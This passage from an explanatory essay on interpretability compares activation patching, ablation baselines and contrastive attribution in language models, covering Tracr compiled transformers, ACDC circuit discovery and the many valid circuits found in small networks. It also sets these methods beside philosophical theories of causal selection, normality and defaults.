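| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

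Much of the last token's special status in these experiments therefore depends on measuring probability. With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The measure and the corruption have to be chosen together, because the corruption determines how much a probability can change.

### Barking rather than crying

The same contrast can help identify which words in a prompt a model relies on. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Standard methods mostly pick out "from", the word just before the prediction. That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but many other verbs would fit as well. The most important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

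Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. The simplest erases one word at a time by setting its vector to zero. If D is the model's score for the actual word minus its score for the foil, the importance of an input word is

D(full prompt) − D(prompt with that word erased).

The other two methods estimate importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive D is to small changes in each input word. These methods need far fewer runs of the model.

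To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar makes one word right and the other wrong. The pairs covered five phenomena, including agreement between subject and verb, between a pronoun and its antecedent, and between words such as "this" and their nouns. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", for example, "sketch", not "lights", determines the verb form. They marked the deciding word in each sentence and checked whether the methods found it.

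In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally did better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. Contrast usually helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction, for example when another noun comes between the subject and its verb.

The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw prompts with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured, making 4,000 guesses in total.

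| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrast produced a statistically significant improvement, but it was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The grammatical tests are therefore better evidence for the method than the user study.

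Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by which input words distinguished them from the actual word. Female pronouns formed a group when the actual word was "he", and singular verbs formed one when it was "go". For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian" and "Italian". One foil can therefore represent a whole contrast class, and the same actual word can have several contrasts that depend on different evidence.

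### The feature behind "4"

The effect in a patching experiment can be the logit difference between two possible next tokens, rather than an output token. Mueller examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in 2024 in Pythia 70M, a model with 70 million weights. Given a list numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". Marks and colleagues had built the circuit from sparse autoencoder features, which they chose by their effect on such a logit difference.

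The circuit contained two mechanisms. One copied patterns from earlier in the text, and the other promoted the next item in a sequence. The second depended on a succession feature in layer 3, but nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it.

Mueller used the same method but replaced the logit difference with the activation of the succession feature. The new circuit contained features missing from the original. In one chain, first-layer features detect particular numbers, second-layer features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and third-layer features detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features that respond to all commas and leads to features that respond only to commas in lists of numbers. The circuit also suggested that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers and less to other ordered lists.

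The original circuit explains why the model predicts "4" rather than another token, while Mueller's explains why the succession feature is active rather than inactive. A number detector can affect whether the succession feature is active without measurably affecting which token the model predicts, even though the feature affects the output. Like the dog bite and the bomb, this is a case in which causation isn't transitive.

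Mueller's example covers one feature in a small model, and he interpreted the other features by inspecting them himself. The new circuit also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect only the texts he used. Tracing everything that affects an internal feature can add many such details. Mueller recommends using more varied texts to filter them out, and suggests that researchers who only want to edit or prune a model may not need the extra features.

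Other researchers use internal targets. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring a name mover head's attention to the right name, which would locate the components that control that attention. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models combine the fragments of a word into one representation. It patches from a prompt where this succeeds into one where it fails, then measures how closely a vector in a late layer matches the one from the successful prompt.

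### Answers longer than one token

Agreement is an unusually easy case because grammar supplies the foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for foils in the mistakes models make on ordinary benchmarks. In one case, a small Qwen model was told to use no commas but wrote one where "and" would have been acceptable. They traced the logit difference between the two tokens back through the network and found that the model had given too little weight to the word "commas" in the instruction.

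They accepted a pair of tokens only if swapping in the alternative corrected the failure and the logit difference was greater than 1. They found such a pair for 41 per cent of failures in mathematics, but for only 17 to 21 per cent in coding, following instructions and tasks that require a series of actions. Their explanations therefore apply only to the minority of failures that can be traced to a single token. For errors that build up over several steps, they propose comparing phrases or whole steps.

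Researchers can sometimes reduce a longer behaviour to one choice. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) measures whether a model is about to cite a source by comparing the logit of an opening square bracket with that of a full stop. The full stop is a clear foil, but the comparison shows only whether the model starts a citation, not whether it cites the right source.

When the answer is a number several tokens long, comparing first tokens may not distinguish it from the alternative. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and subtracts the corresponding total for the correct answer to an altered chart or question. The result is still a log odds, but it compares two complete answers.

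The same calculation works for longer texts. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) takes pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they didn't, and measures the difference in their log probabilities. It then swaps a layer's activations between two versions of a model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting responses to find components that control refusal, sycophancy, and whether a model writes in verse or prose.

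A written-out response, however, is a much less precise foil than "is". Two responses that differ in whether they refuse a request will also differ in wording and perhaps in length. If a patch makes a model refuse in different words, the probability of the chosen refusal may fall even though the model has become more likely to refuse. The relevant contrast is between refusals and non-refusals, which are both large classes of text, and each written-out response is only one member of its class.

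Researchers can avoid this by letting the model write freely and judging what it writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does so for rhyming couplets. In one example, it patches activations from a line ending in "joy" into a run on a line ending in "bliss", and the model ends the next line with "toy". Any rhyme counts, so nobody has to choose a particular word in advance. But the estimates are imprecise. With five pairs of lines and 20 samples for each, the peak effect in a 4-billion-parameter model was 0.48 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.72).

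Rhymes are easy to check, but for other qualities a person or another model has to judge each text. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an earlier version of the work by Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, describes such judgments as costly and too coarse to show much about an intervention's effect. A model trained to score responses gives a finer measure, and *reward-lens* uses changes in that score to find important components inside the scoring model. The preferred and rejected responses serve as the clean and corrupted inputs, and the output is a single number with no foil token.

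## A compiled transformer whose program is known

When two methods find different circuits in a trained network, researchers usually have no independent record of how the network works to check them against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm before they run any experiment. They can then test whether methods that search for circuits recover it. In an early test several methods seemed to fail, apparently because the correct answer was based on a different baseline from the one the methods used.

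### Counting the x's

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns these into MLP layers. Others select positions and average a value over them, and these become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the compiled models much tidier than trained ones.

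One of the programs outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string "y x z x w", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled model has two layers, but only two of its components do any work:

1. The first MLP layer writes 1 at each "x" and 0 everywhere else. For this string, it writes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. The attention head in the second layer averages these numbers over all the positions up to the current one.

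The head gets the ones and zeros from the MLP layer. It also needs each character's position in the string, which it gets directly from the model's input. The input also contains the characters themselves, but the head doesn't use them.

The choice of ablation determines whether the circuit includes the connection, or edge, from the input to the head. Zero ablation deletes the position information, so the head can no longer average over the right characters, and the edge has to be in the circuit. For resample ablation, suppose the replacement comes from the string "z w w y x". The characters are different but the position information is the same, so the head averages the same ones and zeros from the MLP layer and gives the right answer. This is true for any replacement text, so resample ablation leaves the edge out. Like component A in the sum of five and two, the edge is essential but contributes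 the same thing on every prompt.

### Three searches and two answer keys

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used this model to compare three algorithms for finding circuits. The paper's own algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and permanently removing the edge if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can ablate while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring ranks components by their importance, which it estimates from gradients.

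Conmy and colleagues scored the algorithms against a "ground truth" circuit of 10 edges, including the edge from the input to the head. None of the algorithms fully recovered the circuit when the replacement values came from other strings. ACDC also did poorly on a second compiled model, which reverses a list. With zeros as the replacement values instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the published circuit, which contained the edges the model needs under zero ablation, and the algorithms, which searched for the edges it needs under resample ablation. When they scored the searches against the resample circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. They had also modified two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of whole components, so the change of reference circuit doesn't account for all of those two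 algorithms' improvement. ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is the clearest evidence for their explanation.

Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of the problem themselves. In an appendix, they report scrambling the position information in the corrupted inputs because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. Scrambling is a third baseline, and it puts the edge back in the circuit. If the searches that scored poorly also used scrambled positions, the mismatch can't fully explain their failure. Miller and colleagues' results still show that a search can look unreliable only because the circuit used to score it came from a different ablation.

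Researchers continue to use compiled models as test cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 collection of 86 programs with more realistic models. Its creators trained these models so that swapping activations between inputs has the same effect as in the compiled originals. This training doesn't control the effect of replacing activations with zeros, so a reference circuit for these models also needs a stated baseline.

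### One program, two circuits

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. The zero-ablation circuit is right if working out the positions is part of the task, and the resample circuit is right if it isn't.

This doesn't establish that causation is relative. The model runs the same program whichever ablation a researcher chooses, and anyone who reads the program can see what the head does with the position information. Zero ablation tests what the head needs from the input to work at all, while resample ablation tests whether it uses anything from the input that varies between strings. Both tests have definite answers. Researchers also define a circuit as the edges they keep while ablating everything else, so the circuit would depend on the ablation even if causation were not relative.

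Invariantists and contrastivists agree about the result of every experiment, but they can describe the edge differently. Invariantists can call it a cause because removing it would change the output. Contrastivists can say that having the position information rather than none made a difference, but having this string's input rather than the other string's did not.

### Patching flips the decision, but ablation doesn't

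The edge in the compiled model matters under zero ablation but not when its replacement comes from another input. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the opposite can also happen in an idealised network. The network outputs yes if a score is above zero and no if it is below, and several components each contribute to the score. It outputs yes on one input, the donor, and no on another, the receiver.

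Write αᵢ(x) for the activation of component i on input x, and βᵢ for the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the score. Patching the component's donor activation into the receiver's run changes the score by

βᵢ × (αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)).

Ablating the component, which here means deleting its contribution, changes the score by

−βᵢ × αᵢ(receiver).

The effect of patching a component depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on what it contributes on the receiver. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

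Suppose three components each have β = 1, and the network adds a constant 0.5 to the score. Each component's activation is 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver.

| Run | Constant | Three components | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Receiver | 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Receiver with one component patched | 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
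| Receiver with one component ablated | 0.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Receiver with all three ablated | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one of the components flips the answer, but ablating any one of them doesn't, so each component would seem decisive to someone who only patched and dispensable to someone who only ablated them one at a time.

Khemais attributes this to redundancy, since the remaining components keep the answer at no when one is missing. But a network with only one such component can behave the same way. If the constant is −0.5, the receiver's score is −1, patching the component raises it to 0.5, and ablating it raises it only to −0.5. The two methods disagree because ablation sets the component's activation to zero, which is only a third of the way from its original value to its patched value.

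Khemais also presents the disagreement as one between changing a single run and editing the network's weights, which affects every run, but the same paper proves that deleting part of one component's output has identical effects whether a researcher edits the weights or changes the activation during the run. In trained models, the two methods gave scores within 0.00001 of each other. Patching and ablation therefore differ in the example by the replacement value, which is the donor's activation for patching and zero for ablation.

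Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small trained transformer. Each prompt listed pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a key to look up. The marker indicated whether the key was in plain form or in a fixed code, which the model had to undo first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two versions flipped the model's answer 85 per cent of the time. After Khemais ablated the weights behind that output, the model still answered 57 per cent of the receiver prompts correctly.

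The formulas assume that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, which isn't generally true of real networks. Across 39 ablations in five trained models, the theory's predictions tended to be worse where the components interacted more.

### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits can also differ when the baseline stays the same. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations.

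They also started from the algorithm, taking two candidates for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. A match was perfect if swapping the neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

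These numbers partly reflect how easy the tests are to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit that can compute it on its own may not be the one the full network relies on. But Méloux and colleagues removed the rest of the network in the same way each time, so differences in baseline can't explain why so many circuits passed. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest that having several candidates may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it does matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

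Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a task that only required copying. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and the model had to repeat the target. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the repeated words.

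In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one of four bands of word frequency in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC with resample ablation on three separate samples of prompts for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

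To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found only in one condition's circuit. They then compared how much these additions improved accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on other conditions as a share of gain on own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
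| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared fewer than 40 per cent of their edges, hardly more than circuits for different bands did. Yet edges found only in the circuit for rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

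Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, which is practically the same rate as when both prompts came from one band. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found circuits that differed in structure but whose edges still helped across bands.

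Some differences between bands remained. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the more common words, but circuits for the common words scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The added edges also helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. They suspect that resample ablation produced this advantage, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. That evidence is weak, since zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, leaving little to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage was about 5 to 7 points in the three largest models but wasn't statistically significant.

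Even so, the swaps and the shared gains are good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in much the same way. Different lists of components can therefore reflect the same mechanism, as in the compiled model, where one program has two correct circuits.

The same tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

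## The match and the oxygen: normal and default states as baselines

A forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen, yet people say that the lit match caused the fire and rarely mention the oxygen. Psychologists call this causal selection. People pick one or two of the factors an outcome depended on as its causes and treat the rest as background conditions. They agree about the match without anyone saying "rather than", so perhaps every system has a normal state that people use as the baseline unless someone specifies another. If networks had such a state, researchers would not need to argue about what to replace a component with.

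The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that, strictly speaking, the cause was the whole set of conditions. Schaffer reports that Mill called the way people single out one of them "capricious". The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought instead that people pick out departures from the normal course of events, along with deliberate human acts.

What counts as normal varies, though. In Hart and Honoré's example, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not building up food reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus who see a forest fire and blame it on the oxygen in the atmosphere. These choices seem less arbitrary once we know what each party expects, but the Venusians and a forest ranger still disagree about what caused the same fire.

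### What a system does when left alone

In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, Maudlin looks for a more objective standard in the laws of nature. Under Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line when nothing acts on it. The second law describes how forces make it deviate from this behaviour, which Maudlin calls inertial. Where laws have this form, he thinks causes are needed chiefly for deviations from inertial behaviour.

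Suppose that forces act only at very short range. Particle P is at rest, then starts to move, and only particle Q has come near it. Q must have made it move. We can know this without knowing what would have happened if Q had missed. Someone might have set up devices to launch another particle at P in that case. Maudlin objects to stipulating that no such device fires, because choosing what to hold fixed already requires knowing a good deal about what causes what.

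According to Maudlin, people like to think in this way even about things far removed from physics. They treat staying alive as a living body's inertial state, so a coroner looks for a cause of death, although staying alive takes constant work. They think of a neuron as silent until signals from other neurons make it fire. But some systems have no inertial state. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. An occupied cell has no tendency to stay occupied or become empty, so the cause of its next state is the whole three-by-three pattern, which is close to Mill's view of causes in general.

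A transformer resembles both kinds of system. The residual stream has an inertial state because it keeps its value from layer to layer unless a component adds to it, and setting a component's output to zero leaves the stream in that state. An attention head, by contrast, mixes information from several positions using weights that always add up to 1. This design does not give the head a resting state, though training might.

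Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, lets everyday theories as well as scientific ones supply the baseline. A variable's default value is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and its other values are deviant. The default can depend on the level of description. Most people take being alive as the default for a person, but a physiologist who knows how much work staying alive takes might choose being dead. The default can also depend on the starting point. Lazarus is dead before Jesus raises him, so his default is to remain dead.

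Hitchcock uses defaults to explain why omissions seem different from other causes. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee, a bodyguard who has an antidote doesn't use it, and the victim dies. The victim would have lived if either of them had acted differently. But the assassin's act was deviant and so explains the deviant outcome, while the bodyguard's inaction was the default and can't explain the death unless the poison is also mentioned. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on the bodyguard's omission "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is real causation.

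Ned Hall and Peter Menzies have also proposed that causal claims depend on defaults. In the simplest version, which Schaffer sets out, c causes e if and only if e's default would have occurred had c's default occurred. This is Schaffer's own test with defaults in place of the contrasts.

### Ranking situations by normality

Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock replaced the single default with a ranking of whole situations by how normal they are. This ranking is separate from the causal model, which states how the variables depend on one another. In their theory, a factor is a cause only if changing it changes the outcome in some situation at least as normal as what actually happened. A forest with oxygen and no lit match is more normal than the actual one, so the match qualifies, but a forest with a lit match and no oxygen is less normal, so the oxygen does not. If several factors qualify, the best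 cause is the one whose change alters the outcome in the most normal situation.

The ordering helps distinguish cases with the same causal structure. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Now suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the person survives. The assassin's restraint and the antidote were each enough for survival, so the equations are the same as for the fire. But people call the lightning a cause of the fire and usually don't call the antidote a cause of survival.

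In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, the lightning's effect appears when there is neither lightning nor a match, which is more normal than having both. The antidote's effect appears when the coffee contains poison and no antidote. That situation is more normal than the actual one in one respect and less normal in another, so the theory can't rank the two, and the situation doesn't qualify as a baseline.

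But whoever applies the theory supplies the normality ordering. Philosophers disagree about omissions such as the gardener's failure to water the flowers, and Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce either side's verdict by changing the ordering. They accept this, holding that how the variables depend on one another is objective, while judgements about what caused a particular outcome are partly subjective and help people assign responsibility. The theory can therefore predict people's causal judgements only once someone has found out what they consider normal. *Following the FAD*, a study of ordinary causal judgements, reports that Hitchcock's theory and the one he developed with Halpern both fail on variations of a simple scenario. It proposes a repair based on the view that such judgements are closely tied to responsibility.

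### Two people take pens

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave participants a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Each participant rated their agreement with one statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 2.2 for the statement about the professor, while participants on the whole disagreed that the assistant had caused the problem.

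The two acts were equally necessary and equally common, and differed only in whether the rules allowed them. When both groups were allowed to take pens, people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a version in which professors always broke the rule and assistants never took pens, though they were allowed to. People still tended to pick the professor as the cause, so the rule affected their judgments more than how often each group took pens.

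How normal one factor is can also affect causal judgements about another. In a study that Icard and colleagues recount, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a given number. The coin lands heads and the dice total 12. People were less inclined to say Alex won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The difference disappeared when the rules let Alex win with either heads or a high enough dice total.

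### Necessity, sufficiency and what comes to mind

Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often. Let P(C) be the probability that an imagined situation includes the factor C. If it leaves C out, the person tests for necessity by asking whether the outcome would have failed to occur without C, with everything else as it was. If it includes C, the person tests for sufficiency by asking whether C would still have produced the outcome under somewhat different conditions. The strength of C as a cause is the average result:

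strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

If the outcome needs both C and another factor A, then C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If either factor is enough and both are present, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1.

Suppose people include a spark in 10 per cent of the situations they imagine and oxygen in 90 per cent. The spark's strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, while the oxygen's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Both are fully necessary, but the oxygen scores lower because people usually imagine it as present, and oxygen without a spark rarely leads to a fire. The formula also accounts for the pens case, as long as forbidden acts come to mind less readily than permitted ones. For Alex's coin, it gives 0.99 when the dice were likely to succeed and 0.51 when they weren't.

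When either factor is enough, the formula reduces to P(C), so breaking a norm should make someone seem less of a cause. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this prediction, and they tested it in two experiments with 480 participants each. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector, which needs two people in one version and one in another. Billy either has permission to be there or doesn't. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment used improbable events instead of broken rules. The table shows the average ratings, excluding participants who misunderstood the stories.

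| What makes the factor abnormal | What the outcome needs | Rating when normal | Rating when abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It breaks a rule | Both factors | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| It breaks a rule | Either factor | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| It is improbable | Both factors | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| It is improbable | Either factor | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The reversal is hard to explain if people simply blame whoever breaks a rule, since Billy breaks the same rule in both versions. Blame may still play a part, because breaking a rule raised the ratings less in a story with a good outcome. Icard and colleagues say that the results fit their formula but do not prove that people sample alternatives. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, say that research on these effects often neglects what the agents in a story know.

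The two tests closely resemble noising and denoising, and the two versions of the motion detector match Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Icard and colleagues also combine the test results, giving necessity more weight the more unusual the factor is. A researcher could weight noising and denoising in the same way, but the score would mainly predict which component people would call the cause, and would add nothing to what the two experiments already measured about the network.

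### Correlation across imagined situations

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, offer a rival model. A factor seems causal to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the situations people imagine, which are a compromise between what happened and what they expected. If we ignore the pull of what happened and sample only by probability, the correlation for a factor C in an outcome that also needs A is

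√[P(A) × (1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A) × P(C))].

With the same numbers as before, this gives 0.94 for the spark and 0.10 for the oxygen. Out of 100 imagined situations, 10 contain a spark, and 9 of those also contain oxygen and burn. Oxygen is present in 90 situations, but only those 9 burn.

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reports data detailed enough to compare such models. In the study's story, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one version, he wins a dollar if the first ball is green and the second is blue; in another, he wins if either ball is the right colour. The researchers varied the proportions of green and blue balls separately, from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. For each combination, people rated how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

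An early version of the correlation model sampled only by probability. When Joe needed both colours, its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.79 for Icard and colleagues' formula and 0.61 for a measure based on Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking. All three figures include an adjustment for how causal the other draw was. When either colour was enough, the correlations for the model and Icard and colleagues' formula were both just over 0.6.

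But in that version, people also rated the green ball as more causal when a blue one was less likely. The correlation model predicts this. Icard and colleagues' formula doesn't, because when either factor is enough, the formula depends only on P(C). The effect was fairly weak and came mostly from cases where a blue ball was certain, so it only slightly favours the correlation model.

A model's close fit to people's judgements doesn't show how they reach them. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested models on probabilistic causes, both near to the outcome and further back, and found that a new sampling model performed as well as the leading ones. People also sometimes treat several factors together as a cause, as Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) found in two experiments reported in *Plural Causes*. A formula that scores one factor at a time misses such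 causes, as does patching one attention head at a time.

### Ablation values as defaults

An ablation value can be read as an assumption about what a component does by default. In the sum of five and two, component A is like the oxygen because it contributes 5 on every prompt. Mean and resample ablation use that normal value as the baseline, so they leave the 5 in place. Zero ablation uses absence as the baseline, as Putnam's Venusians do with oxygen, so A counts as the larger cause.

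Mean ablation treats a component's average output as normal, although the component may never produce that value. Suppose a component outputs 3 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −3 when it is singular, and both are equally common. The mean is 0, which corresponds to neither singular nor plural. Later components may never have received such a value in training.

Resample ablation draws a value from normal cases, much as people do in Icard and colleagues' model. If the subject is plural, half of the draws return the same 3 and half reverse it to −3. The component really takes both values, but −3 may be abnormal in combination with the rest of the run, because the other components still carry information about a plural subject. Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole situations by normality, so a run with a common value in the wrong place could rank as less normal than the original run.

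Zero is most plausibly a default when a unit is normally inactive, as many sparse autoencoder features are. Mueller's exception for these features fits Maudlin's picture of a neuron, which does nothing until something makes it fire. Suppose a feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens, with an average value of 5 when active. Its overall mean is 0.05, and 99 per cent of randomly resampled values are exactly 0. When the feature is active, the zero, mean and resampling baselines therefore nearly always give almost the same comparison, but only zero is always a value the feature commonly takes.

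This argument doesn't extend to features that are active on most tokens. It also applies only to one feature at a time. Each feature may usually be inactive, but some features are active on any given token, so a run with all of them at zero is not normal.

What counts as normal also depends on which prompts the researcher is considering. Among sentences in which John gives Mary a drink, a repeated name is a normal background condition, like oxygen when a match is lit. Wang and colleagues made it abnormal by using a baseline averaged over sentences with three different names. Like the physiologist who takes death as the default, they were studying something that the ordinary baseline already includes.

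The comparison with human judgement fails because people mean more by "normal" than "frequent". People picked the professor as the cause even in the version where professors always took pens and assistants never did. Halpern and Hitchcock also count norms of proper function, such as how a heart is supposed to work. An average or a random draw from a dataset reflects only frequency.

A network's training objective scores the model's output but doesn't specify what each component should do. For example, we can't tell from the usual output of GPT-2 small's negative name movers whether they are working badly or usefully preventing overconfident mistakes. Optimal ablation takes performance into account by replacing a component's output with the constant that reduces performance least, but the researcher still chooses the task on which performance is measured.

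### Do defaults add anything to contrasts?

Schaffer thinks contrasts are enough without defaults. Forest rangers take the oxygen for granted and want to know what ignited the fire, while the Venusians take lightning for granted and want to know why it started a fire here. Both can accept that the presence rather than the absence of oxygen caused a fire rather than no fire. They differ only in whether they are considering the absence of oxygen as an alternative. Schaffer also points out that the leading default theories add defaults to causal models, which already contain contrasts.

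In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue against adding defaults. Icard and colleagues count them among those who think norms affect causal judgements by making some alternatives seem more relevant. On this view, normality influences which contrast people think of, but causation itself does not depend on it.

Schaffer admits some gaps in his account of selection. If the rangers have no alternative to oxygen in mind, "the oxygen caused the fire" has no clear interpretation, and its denial shouldn't have one either. Yet rangers would deny it, and Schaffer relies on such denials in his argument against invariantism. He also notes that selection seems to apply mainly to causes and hardly at all to effects, so selection may need a separate explanation.

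The best argument for defaults comes from cases that have the same structure but that people treat differently, such as the lightning and the antidote. The forest would have burned without the lightning, and the person would have survived without the antidote. By Schaffer's test, then, neither made a difference if we change only one factor. Schaffer thinks the most promising argument for defaults is Hall's use of them to distinguish such cases. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, also relies on a prior distinction between default and deviant states in a theory that identifies effects by tracing the consequences of a cause.

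Schaffer's objection is convincing for most patching results, because once a researcher has stated the replacement value, calling it normal adds nothing to what the experiment measured. Defaults matter more when components can stand in for one another. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small resemble the antidote, because they contribute noticeably only after an ablation has disabled the usual name movers, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit, but someone who considered only normal situations would leave them out.

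## Knocked-out genes and damaged brains: baselines in biology

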